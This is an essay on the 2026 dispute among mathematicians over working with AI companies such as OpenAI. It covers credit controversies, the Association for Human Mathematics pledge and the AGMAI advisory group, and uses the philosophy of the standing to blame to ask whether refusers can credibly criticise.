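# Can scientists who refuse to work with AI companies credibly demand better practice from them?

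## How mathematicians came to divide over working with AI companies

During 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians quarrelled over how to deal with the companies that owned them. Most of the quarrel concerned OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. By late October more than a thousand mathematicians had joined the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge to give commercial AI companies no labour, advice or publicity. Nine others had formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) to advise such companies without pay. One of the nine, Martin Hairer, asked how mathematicians could complain about the companies if they refused to say what better practice would be. Opponents of the group answered that well-known advisers improve a company's reputation whether or not it takes their advice.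 Doctors have had much the same argument about working with drug and formula-milk companies, and psychologists about working with military interrogators.

### How mathematicians check, credit and absorb results

A mathematician who has proved a theorem writes a paper and sends it to a journal, where an editor asks one or more specialists to referee it. The referees look for mistakes and consider whether the result is new, whether it matters, and whether the paper credits the people whose ideas it uses. Credit is unusually important in mathematics because nobody can patent a theorem, and universities hire and promote largely on who proved what. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) counts attribution among the values of the field, partly because a named author is responsible for the correctness of the work.

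Publication is only one stage in getting a proof understood. Mathematicians also give talks on it, answer questions, find shorter arguments, and after some years may reduce it to a few pages of a textbook. Much of this happens in seminars, where understanding spreads from one person to the field. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn gave a practical reason for putting understanding first: people who lack it often cannot tell which question they need answered, so a service that gives answers without reasons would serve them badly.

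Mathematicians write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step, which all but rules out error. This takes over one part of the referee's job, but it does not show where an idea came from or why the theorem is true. That is why the mathematicians who objected in 2026 to OpenAI's largest results mostly did not dispute that the results were correct.

### From the unit-distance result to Navier–Stokes

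Mathematicians received OpenAI's first great success of the year fairly well. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the count would grow no faster than n raised to a power that approaches 1. On 20 May OpenAI announced, in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026), arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In that paper Timothy Gowers, who has won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Thomas Bloom gave a "moderated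 yes" on whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem.

The announcement was also an advertisement, and it quoted the mathematicians' praise at length. Within days OpenAI released a video in which Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, spoke well of its products as research aids. Michael Harris of Columbia University objected to this pattern. In *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Star, he said the leading laboratories were locked in a "competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investors.

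Harris belonged to the working group behind the Leiden Declaration, published on 2 June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, the discipline's world body. Work on it began before the unit-distance result, when about 60 people met at Leiden University in September 2025. A smaller group then spent eight months on the text, which sets out standards for individuals, institutions, governments and industry. The group objected to companies announcing results by press release, on "market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them and often without the information needed to do so. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, had in mind Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system. As Sloman reported in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (2026), the company announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods did not appear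 in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

Credit became the main grievance in August. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten new results from a version of Astra, its next major model, that it used internally and had not released. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing charges. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the company posted a 249-page manuscript with a complete Lean proof of every result. According to the press release, the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

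Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that specialists who read the manuscript found this was wrong for two of the most exciting results. One result concerned how tightly balls can be packed in a space with very many dimensions. The manuscript presented its central argument as new, but Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised it as one he and a collaborator had published in 2016. The other result settled an old question in group theory, the study of symmetry, and its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Miller called the omissions deliberate and systematic, and spoke of research misconduct.

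The evidence supports the complaint about credit better than the charge of intent. OpenAI corrected its wording and promised small updates to the paper, but maintained that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge group theorist who was also critical, thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas properly in the paper. He blamed "the big PR machine" for the exaggeration.

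A month later, a new result turned irritation into a crisis. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars, as one of its seven Millennium Prizes, for determining whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explained the key approach, which relies on the fact that the official problem statement allows an outside force to push on the fluid. Most experts had treated this force as a detail, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that it might be enough to cause a blowup. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their idea with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. On 15 August, with extensive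 help from AI models, they proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up under a smooth force. Lean confirmed the proof, but the English text that the models produced was barely readable, and the two men began rewriting it.

OpenAI gave its own chronology in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all those still open. The successful group of AI agents, with about 10,000 running at once, reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. Formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours. The company published on 8 September and said it would not claim the prize. The proof relies on an outside force, which the official problem statement permits, though some mathematicians regard this as a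 loophole.

Late the previous evening, Buckmaster had posted the Euler work with a long complaint. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) summarised the allegations. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned of from his and Alpöge's work, and asked whether drafts they had typed into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had played any part. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads mathematics at OpenAI, had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said he was asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when he threatened to go public.

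OpenAI agreed that the rumour had prompted its effort and that the pair's result on the forced Euler equations came first. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had "helped improve our models". The authorship dispute rests on two men's conflicting accounts of private calls. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reported Bubeck's denial, along with an apology for one remark, and noted that TNW had verified neither account.

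The mathematics doesn't settle whether OpenAI copied Buckmaster and Alpöge either. OpenAI's agents disproved regularity for the Euler equations without any outside force, which is a different theorem from the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* found that the company's method on the full problem resembled theirs. OpenAI says it had assigned separate groups of agents to every official version of the problem, with and without a force. That would innocently explain the resemblance, and nobody has shown that OpenAI copied anything. Even if it didn't, part of the grievance remains, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were using OpenAI's tools, and when the company heard that somebody was close to a great result, it spent millions of dollars to get there too. Any researcher who uses a company's products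 on unpublished work has reason to worry about that.

### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao and Hairer, published a declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems and might one day speed up real understanding, but they objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Such problems have served as landmarks, they wrote, because a solution used to be a sure sign of new methods, which the community would then study and simplify. They argued that companies that rush to announce solutions leave no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. The medallists thought that ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to do that work afterwards.

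Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely, as happened before the Leiden Declaration. The letter's omissions reflect this haste. Its signatories wanted mathematicians, companies and society to address the problem urgently, but they listed no steps that companies should take and did not ask anyone to stop working with them.

More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about mathematics and AI. The post also included a dissent from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thought the medallists' objections would "not age well". Nguyen pointed out that mathematicians already live with proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and he saw AI as a continuation of that history.

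Gowers's dissent, in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), came from a different position. He agreed that mathematics was in crisis. But he and some other mathematicians care first about solving problems and value understanding mainly as a means to that end, and he did not want to tell such mathematicians that their temperament was wrong. He disclosed that he had contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, early access to some models and free use of the most expensive ones, but received no payment. One of his worries was that the community might become "bitterly divided".

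### A pledge and an advisory group

By then, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) had already announced itself, on 12 September, the day after the letter, with the aim of protecting mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026) that its founders had begun work on it before the Navier–Stokes news. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that mathematics' current relationship with the companies was "both harmful and short-sighted".

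Everyone who joins the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) makes two public commitments, according to its *Members* page. They agree not to provide commercial AI companies with "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity". They also agree not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts, a rule that also covers referee reports and lecture notes. Members can choose to join an "AI-free caucus", which also rules out using AI models in their research, whether to find proofs, explore examples or pose questions.

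In the founding announcement, the first commitment was only "not to work for AI companies", which an unpaid adviser might honestly promise. The version on the membership page also covers consultation, which rules out joining AGMAI. The page listed 808 members on 8 October, of whom 532 belonged to the caucus. On 21 October the figures were 1,008 and 654, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). On each date, about a third of the members had therefore declined to renounce AI in their own research.

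AGMAI began when OpenAI asked several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to the group's announcement on 21 September (Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, 2026). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They take no payment, promise to publish their recommendations, and offer advice to any company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, but they have no power over what a company does with that advice. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of significant results that the company said its internal model had produced.

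The nine were not a pro-company group. Hairer had signed the medallists' letter ten days earlier, and Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, had written the union's endorsement of the *Leiden Declaration*.

On 6 October OpenAI released its results in more than 700 files. The association replied the next day in the *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to discontinue their work with OpenAI. AHM also accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's first piece of advice, which was that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. AHM was thus holding the company to other mathematicians' advice, although its own members refuse to advise. OpenAI made a second release on 26 October.

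Tao published AHM's statement as a guest post on his blog, as he had AGMAI's announcement, but that is no evidence that he led either group. His own position was mixed. By September he looked back on the OpenAI video with some discomfort, calling it "that infamous advertisement". Yet in a note introducing Green's *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), he supported the letter but said he could not sign it because he had worked "in various collaborations with the AI industry".

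### What "credibly demand" can mean

Whether people who refuse to work with AI companies can credibly demand better practice involves three separate questions, about their standing, their knowledge and their leverage. A critic may well have one of these without the others.

Standing is the moral entitlement to blame someone or make a demand of them, and it is distinct from whether the complaint is true. Suppose Miller had once used a colleague's argument without credit. OpenAI could then fairly have asked who he was to object, but his own 2016 argument would still have gone uncredited. Hairer's question can be read as a claim that a critic who will not help loses the standing to complain. A remark by Fournier-Facio in Scientific American suggests the opposite. He said that OpenAI now takes a full part in high-level research and "should be held to the same academic standards that we are".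 If he is right, the company brought itself under those standards by entering the field, and a critic can demand that it meet them without having offered it anything first.

A demand may also lack credibility because the person making it does not know what to ask for. Some demands require no inside knowledge. For example, anyone who has read the 2016 paper can ask OpenAI to cite it. It is harder to decide how to publish several hundred results that nobody outside the company has seen, and an adviser who talks to the company is better placed to judge that. AHM has instead centred its working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies, all of which mathematicians control.

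Leverage is the ability to make a company worse off if it ignores a demand and better off if it meets it. The Leiden working group acknowledged that its position was weak, writing that mathematicians have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" to the one they have in public policy. The year's events give mixed evidence of how much the companies need outsiders. OpenAI reached the Navier–Stokes proof with its own staff, its own agents and a great deal of money. For the unit-distance result, it relied on outside mathematicians to check and explain the argument, and it put their praise in its announcement. AHM withholds those services. But its pledge, as written, specifies no change in conduct that would end it, so a company that behaved better would get nothing from AHM's members in return.

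Buckmaster's case shows that a critic can have a legitimate complaint and clear questions but little lasting leverage. He had an obvious right to complain about how OpenAI had treated him, and he knew precisely which questions he wanted it to answer. But his leverage was the threat to tell the public, and once he had done so, he could no longer use that threat.

"Refusal" needs the same care, because a mathematician may turn down a job at an AI company, decline to advise one, keep out of its publicity or avoid its models, and few people do all four. Buckmaster used OpenAI's products up to the time of his complaint against the company. Gowers accepts free access to the models and gives advice, but takes no money. A third of AHM's members have ruled out working with the companies but have not ruled out using their software. None of these groups can bind the profession. Seven thousand people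 signed a letter that does not call on anyone to refuse anything, and about a thousand joined an association that does. Hairer asks how mathematicians can complain and yet decline to help, but the complaint and the refusal may come from different people, and the charge of inconsistency applies only to those who do both.

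## Does refusing to advise forfeit the right to complain?

Hairer published *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) on 22 September, the day after the group announced itself. He conceded to its opponents that the nine members do not represent the range of opinion among mathematicians, and that the companies can ignore whatever they say. He also expected the companies to spin the group's statements, using publicity departments far larger than any mathematicians could assemble. In the group's defence, he cited its independence. Nobody else takes part in its conversations, and apart from confidentiality requirements, the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

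He then gave four reasons for accepting. Together with the facts they rely on, they make the following argument:

1. AI companies have released important mathematical results with poor scholarship and little effort at presentation.
2. OpenAI has asked mathematicians how to do better.
3. People who refuse to answer that question cannot then complain about the conduct, whether or not the company asked in good faith.
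4. AI raises questions about attribution, priority and understanding, and it makes no sense to take an "ostrich" approach to them by refusing on principle to talk to the companies.
5. Turning OpenAI down without even trying would hand it an easy publicity win, because it could portray mathematicians as out-of-touch Luddites.
6. The signatories of the Fields medallists' letter said that the companies must help to address these problems, so a signatory who declined the first chance to open a channel to them would be a hypocrite.
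7. Therefore mathematicians whom a company asks for advice should give it.

Hairer drew the conclusion only about himself, calling himself a potential hypocrite. But he phrased the third premise as a question about mathematicians in general ("how could we then complain about this behaviour?"), and if that premise is sound, it counts against everyone who refuses to advise.

Only premises 3 and 6 concern the entitlement to complain. The remarks about ostriches and Luddites are about tactics. A mathematician could accept both, decide that refusing was a mistake, and still be entitled to object to what OpenAI did. Neither remark is especially strong even as a tactical argument. AHM's members won't consult for the companies, but they respond publicly to the companies' releases and work on policies for journals and departments, so they are hardly ignoring the problem. As for publicity, Po-Shen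 Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, found that outsiders had reacted to the mathematicians' open letters with more sympathy than hostility, but the economist Joshua Gans had already attributed the protest to "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Loh wrote this two days before AGMAI announced itself. Mathematicians can evidently attract that description just by complaining, though an outright refusal to talk might make it more persuasive.

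### How a critic can lose standing

Philosophers' recent interest in standing owes much to G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006). Cohen began with an Israeli ambassador's statement that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. He asked whether Israel was in a position to make that criticism, even if the criticism was correct. Someone accused of a wrong may deny doing it, justify it or offer an excuse. Cohen pointed out that they can also leave the charge unanswered and challenge the accuser's right to make it.

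Cohen described two such challenges. The first is "Look who's talking". If Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing an evening at their club, Goldstein can reply that Shapiro missed two the week before. The second is "You're involved in it yourself", which applies to a critic who ordered the act, helped with it, supplied the means or left the accused with no reasonable alternative. A Nazi officer cannot condemn a subordinate for obeying the officer's own orders, though the rest of us can.

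OpenAI could not reply "Look who's talking" to a mathematician merely because they had refused to advise it. That reply works only against a critic who has done something similar, and declining to give advice is very different from publishing an argument without crediting its source. It would work against a mathematician who had also neglected to cite people, whether or not they sat on AGMAI.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, made a broader version of this charge in one of the two responses Proofs and Prompts published to the medallists' letter. Universities judge mathematicians by their lists of papers, and he thought it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. The criticism is fair to senior mathematicians who complain of mass production, since they helped build the system. But it applies no more to people who refuse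 to advise than to anyone else. AHM has also made hiring one of its three main subjects.

"You're involved in it yourself" would apply only if the refusal left OpenAI with no reasonable alternative to bad scholarship. The mathematician Jerome Buzzi pointed out an obvious alternative in a comment beneath Hairer's post the next day. He wrote that the companies "could easily have hired a number of academic mathematicians" to help them meet academic standards, if they had any interest in doing so. He suggested that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and learn to understand the new tools.

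Buzzi's reply is right about OpenAI's alternatives, but he overstates how much hiring mathematicians helped. OpenAI already employed mathematicians in August, when specialists found that it had presented published ideas as new. If Fournier-Facio was right to blame the company's publicity staff for the exaggeration, the company already had people who knew the rules. That makes it even harder to blame the bad scholarship on mathematicians who would not advise. It also suggests a use for independent advisers that Buzzi overlooks. They can publish their recommendations, which a company's employees usually cannot do.

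### Why hypocrisy should matter at all

Cohen's two replies do not explain why having done the same thing disqualifies a critic. R. Jay Wallace's 2010 explanation is that when I blame you, I commit myself to examining my own behaviour by the same rule. If I don't, I expose you to disapproval while shielding myself from it, and so treat my interests as more important than yours. Wallace thought this violated the equal standing of persons.

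Patrick Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019) proposed a simpler test, that critics have standing if they are committed to the values by which they condemn the act. They must at least accept those values as genuine and have some motivation to live by them. Having done the same wrong is only evidence that a critic lacks this commitment. Todd imagines a shopkeeper, Samuel, who has never stolen anything but would gladly shoplift from other shops if he could get to them. Samuel has no more right than a shopkeeper who steals to rage at a shoplifter, because only luck separates the two. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who would rush out results just as OpenAI did, given OpenAI's models, does not gain standing to complain by never having had the chance.

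Todd's test also gives Hairer's third premise its most plausible form. If someone says that proper attribution matters enormously but will not spend an afternoon explaining it to the people who keep getting it wrong, one might reasonably wonder how much that person cares. But the refusal of AHM's members is weak evidence of indifference, because there are other explanations for it. They may think that the company already knows the rules or that it will use their names in its advertising, and many of them give their time to journal policy instead.

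Some philosophers doubt that critics need standing. Macalester Bell argued against the idea in 2013, as did Matt King in *Skepticism about the Standing to Blame* (2019). According to Reis-Dennis's *Blame's Topography* (2025), King thinks hypocritical critics have the wrong priorities because they should be attending to their own faults, but they haven't lost a permission to criticize that other people have. If King is right, a scientist who refuses to advise AI companies might be using their time badly but could still complain as freely as anyone else.

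Arguments about standing can also drift far from the original wrong. A later paper from the University of Haifa, *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism?*, turns the test on Cohen and concludes that he had no standing to criticise Israel's criticism. Yaure is more hopeful about such exchanges. In *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, he argues that challenging a critic's standing starts a conversation that may help both sides understand the alleged wrong better. Hairer's question can help in this way even if its implied answer is mistaken, because it presses refusers to say what they want the companies to do.

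### A request made in bad faith

Hairer said that his point held "irrespective of whether that ask is being done in good faith", which makes it harder to defend. If OpenAI sincerely wants to know how to release its results and nobody will tell it, the silence may contribute to the next bad release. But if the company asked only to look responsible, and would have done the same thing whatever mathematicians replied, their silence changed nothing and they share no responsibility for the outcome. Declining to answer an insincere question also doesn't show that they don't care about the answer. A diner who falls ill after a meal can complain about the restaurant without agreeing to advise its kitchen, and the manager has even less ground to object if he asked for advice only for show.

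Hairer's claim is partly right, because answering a company can produce evidence about its sincerity. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is sincere until somebody answers it. Once mathematicians have said publicly how a company should release a result, it can no longer plead ignorance, and anyone can compare its next release with what they said. This is a good reason to answer even a cynical question. But a mathematician can publish an answer without joining a group, accepting confidentiality or speaking to the company. Hairer therefore needs a further argument to get from his premise, that it is wrong to refuse to answer, to his conclusion that mathematicians should agree to advise.

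The best such argument is that some questions do not yet have an answer to publish. Hairer admitted that the nine had not decided on the best way forward, because nothing like this had happened before, and he invited comments through a form on the group's website. Mathematicians have long had a rule that authors should cite the paper an idea came from, but they had no rule for releasing hundreds of results at once. To make a sensible one, somebody probably has to talk to the people who hold the results. That is a real reason for some mathematicians to advise, but not for the others to keep quiet about missing citations.

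### Refusers who state a standard, and refusers who don't

A mathematician who signed the *Leiden Declaration* in June and joined AHM in September had told the companies what she expected of them well before OpenAI asked anyone for advice. She has answered Hairer's question, so it doesn't count against her.

A scientist who refuses to advise AI companies may also rely on a standard that other people wrote, as the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) did when it held OpenAI to AGMAI's advice. This is awkward, because there would have been no advice to cite if everyone had followed AHM's example. But if AHM took unfair advantage of anyone, it was AGMAI, so OpenAI cannot use the point in its own defence.

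A refuser who will not state any standard is in a weaker position. In *Let's See You Do Better* (2023), Todd addresses a similar problem and defends the rule that one should criticise somebody by a standard only if one does better by it oneself. In one example, Dan mocks Lucy's drawing of a dragon, and Lucy tells him to do better. If Dan then draws a superb dragon, his criticism stands.

Hairer's question resembles Lucy's retort but asks for something else. Todd's rule requires Dan to draw better than Lucy, not to give her lessons, so a mathematician who credits sources carefully meets it without advising anyone. Critics who name no standard cannot meet it, because nobody can tell what standard to judge them by. They may well be right that a release was bad, but they haven't told the company what it could do in response, and an observer may suspect that nothing would satisfy them.

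Some refusers have stated a very demanding standard, though they may seem to have none. AHM said of the October release that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". People who believe that can answer Hairer's question about how to publish such results better by saying that the company should not have set out to produce them. The company may find this useless as advice, but it is a clear demand.

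### Critics who use the products

About a third of AHM's members have not promised to keep AI models out of their research, though some may not use the models anyway. Those who do use them could be accused of hypocrisy. Whether that accusation is fair depends on what they complain about.

Isserow and Klein propose that hypocrites are people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority. They point out that a mismatch between words and actions isn't enough, because people often change their minds or give in to weakness. A mathematician who uses ChatGPT to look for examples and complains that OpenAI left out a citation hasn't undermined her authority, because she hasn't left out any citations herself, and customers don't normally give up the right to object to a company's behaviour by paying for its product. Buckmaster's complaint depended on his being a customer, since one of his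 worries was what had happened to the drafts he typed into Codex.

Someone who condemns the tools themselves is in a different position. The Association for Human Mathematics says on its website that AI tools "pose a fundamental threat to scientific practice and mathematical understanding", and it also mentions the industry's effects on society and the environment. A member who endorses all this and relies on the models every day invites both of Cohen's replies, that she is doing what she condemns and that her subscription helps pay for it.

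A critic can reduce the problem by admitting her own part in what she criticises. Todd discusses a man, Paul, who abandoned his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world, came to regret it, and at 45 condemns a younger man for doing the same. Todd thinks Paul may blame the younger man but must not sound as if he could never understand such behaviour. Similarly, a mathematician who writes "we have all become too dependent on these models, and I am no exception" keeps her right to criticise, which she would endanger by writing as if only other people used them. Tao's unease about his appearance in OpenAI's video is a criticism of this sort, because it begins with his own conduct.

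### Whether cooperation costs a critic more

AHM's members can turn Hairer's argument around. On its website, the association says they "strive not to be complicit" and accuses the industry of using mathematics to advertise its products whatever the consequences for the discipline. In Cohen's terms, OpenAI can tell an adviser "You helped me to do it", but it can never say that to someone who refused to advise it. If several mathematicians help a company plan a release that goes badly, and then condemn it, the company can reply that they knew what it intended and lent their expertise anyway. So perhaps advising a company, rather than refusing to, puts the right to complain at risk.

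Todd quotes an example from King that makes this more persuasive, because the critic in it may have done nothing wrong. Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to dinner at a restaurant next door to a wonderful ice cream shop. Linus gives in, and Charlie scolds him. Charlie was perhaps free to choose that restaurant, but Linus can fairly resent being scolded by the person who led him there. Advisers may likewise have acted with the best intentions and still be the wrong people to denounce what followed.

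Todd argues that involvement in a wrong does not by itself remove someone's standing to blame others for it. He imagines a Nazi commander, Jonas, who secretly opposes the regime and saves as many prisoners as he can. When Jonas hears of an escape, he has to send someone to inspect the fence, and he picks Thomas, the soldier he thinks most likely to let the prisoners go. Thomas raises the alarm instead. Although Jonas gave the order, he can surely blame Thomas for carrying it out. Todd concludes that the ordinary commander lacks standing because he approves of the killing. He thinks Charlie has a weaker right to scold because Charlie's choice of restaurant suggests that he did not care much about the diet. If Todd is right, AGMAI's members can condemn a release they advised on, provided they took part to improve it and would hold themselves to the same standards.

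I find Todd's case of Jonas convincing, but it leaves AHM with a good argument about appearances.

The public can't know what Jonas really thinks or what advisers tell a company in confidence. Todd separates the moral standing to blame from a person's reputation as a reliable judge, which takes longer to repair. His example is a film critic who gives a glowing review to a film that everyone later recognises as a disaster. She can admit the mistake at once, but readers will doubt her taste for some time. Similarly, a mathematician who has worked with OpenAI may have every right to criticise it but still struggle to persuade people that their criticism, or any praise, is impartial.

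Mathematicians have already used their distance from AI companies as a credential. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the dangers of AI. Near the start of the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they stated, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." Green explained that people often respond to warnings about AI by asking whether they are just hype from the companies, and that mathematicians could say they had reached their view independently. Presenting themselves this way meant doing without Tao's signature.

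The complicity argument therefore gives mathematicians a good reason to refuse, especially if they expect to speak to the public about the companies, but it does not show that the advisers have lost their credibility. AHM itself relied on AGMAI's advice, which would make little sense if advising OpenAI had made the group's judgement worthless.

Before he joined AGMAI, Gowers had already disclosed ties to OpenAI and said he hoped, perhaps naively, that readers would not dismiss his views because of them. He added that he had more cause to resent the technology than to promote it. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models had succeeded without that insight, which removed one of the main motives for the work.

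He also agreed with much of the medallists' letter, and he supported its view that people learn from working on problems they fail to solve with a story from his childhood. At about 11, while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those differ by 6 each time. He found that taking differences repeatedly leads to a constant for any power. He never got near a proof of the theorem, but he understood the subject far better when he met it later at school.

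He disagreed with the letter's ranking of understanding above solving problems, and the disagreement was an old one. About 25 years earlier, his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* had described a spectrum of attitudes to the two, and he thought it had been good for the subject to have mathematicians all along it.

Hairer's worry about hypocrisy thus never applied to Gowers, who had not signed the demand that the companies act and was free to turn AGMAI down. He joined four days after publishing his post. If Todd is right that standing to complain depends on commitment to the values behind the complaint, Gowers has as much standing as any of the 25 medallists to object to missing citations. He would have less standing to complain that OpenAI puts solving problems ahead of understanding them, since he has defended mathematicians who do the same.

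## What advising OpenAI achieved

AGMAI published its advice on 29 September, eight days after it announced itself, and OpenAI released its results a week later. The advice and OpenAI's account of its release are both public, so anyone can compare them. OpenAI followed several of the recommendations at least in part, though it was already doing some of what they called for. It declined the most burdensome request.

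### The survey behind the advice

The group's first task arose from OpenAI's announcement *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published the day the group appeared. The company said that an internal model, which it had begun training only on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems besides Navier–Stokes. Mathematicians therefore knew that many results existed, but not what they were or how the model had proved them.

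AGMAI put a form on its website asking what it would mean to release such results responsibly. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that over 600 people replied and that "a clear plurality" of them supported the recommendations the group then drew up. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected. On the page that carried the form, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the group had promised not to make replies public without permission, so nobody outside it can tell how much disagreement there was.

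Even so, 600 replies in about a week was a much wider consultation than the Fields medallists did before their letter. The form also let mathematicians influence the advice without any contact with OpenAI, since their replies went to nine colleagues and not to the company. Some of the credit for whatever the advice achieved belongs to those who answered the form but didn't advise OpenAI themselves.

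### What AGMAI asked companies to do

AGMAI opened its recommendations by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists could not use. OpenAI had not invited this request. AGMAI said it did not endorse the practice, and the rest of its advice was for companies that continued it.

AGMAI's reasoning started from an old rule, that the authors of a paper should understand its argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Someone can now obtain a proof from an AI model without being able to do any of those things. To deal with this, the group adopted three principles:

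1. A company that produces significant mathematical results should release them responsibly, and as soon as possible.
2. A company that releases substantial work nobody yet understands must make sure that human understanding follows, and should help to pay for it.
3. Mathematicians should lead the effort to understand the results. AI companies should not direct it, even when their own models produced them.

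If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI recommends the conventional steps of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks on it. AGMAI had to invent more of its recommendations for papers that nobody understands.

The group wanted companies to do two jobs before releasing such a paper, instead of leaving them to mathematicians. One was to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model had found the ideas independently. The other was to have a model rewrite the proof as a normal mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI conceded that current models might not reach the standard expected of a mathematician in either job, but said that companies must still do their best.

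Both requests responded to complaints from August. Stephen Miller had found his own argument presented as new, and Henry Yuen had struggled with the write-up of a result in quantum complexity. Yuen complained in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the interesting parts were deep in the paper, with nothing to point them out. He wished that OpenAI "had spent a couple more prompts" on tidying it. There was a Lean proof, but it didn't help him understand the result.

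AGMAI asked companies to deposit their papers in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls. Each paper should have a permanent, citable identifier, and the repository should record every later change and preferably allow comments. The group also strongly recommended that companies stop using mathematical results to market their models. Companies should provide formal versions of their proofs as far as possible, and where formalising a proof would take too long, they should state clearly how much of it a computer has checked.

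The most novel recommendations concerned how the results came about. For every result, AGMAI wanted the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing. Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, had called for something similar on his Columbia University blog the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He argued that mathematicians should borrow a rule from experimental science, where anyone who publishes a result must also describe the experiment. The details would let others use the same methods and help settle disputes about priority. They would also show whether a result came from human insight or from somebody typing in "solve problem X", which might affect whether a journal should publish it.

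Some of Woit's readers thought this was unfair. One pointed out that a proof a computer can check is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human authors to make their inspiration repeatable. Another, Michael Bussmann, asked why people should demand more of a language model than of other humans. Woit answered that mathematicians needed to know how the new tools produced their results to decide how to deal with them, and that reproducibility was not the point.

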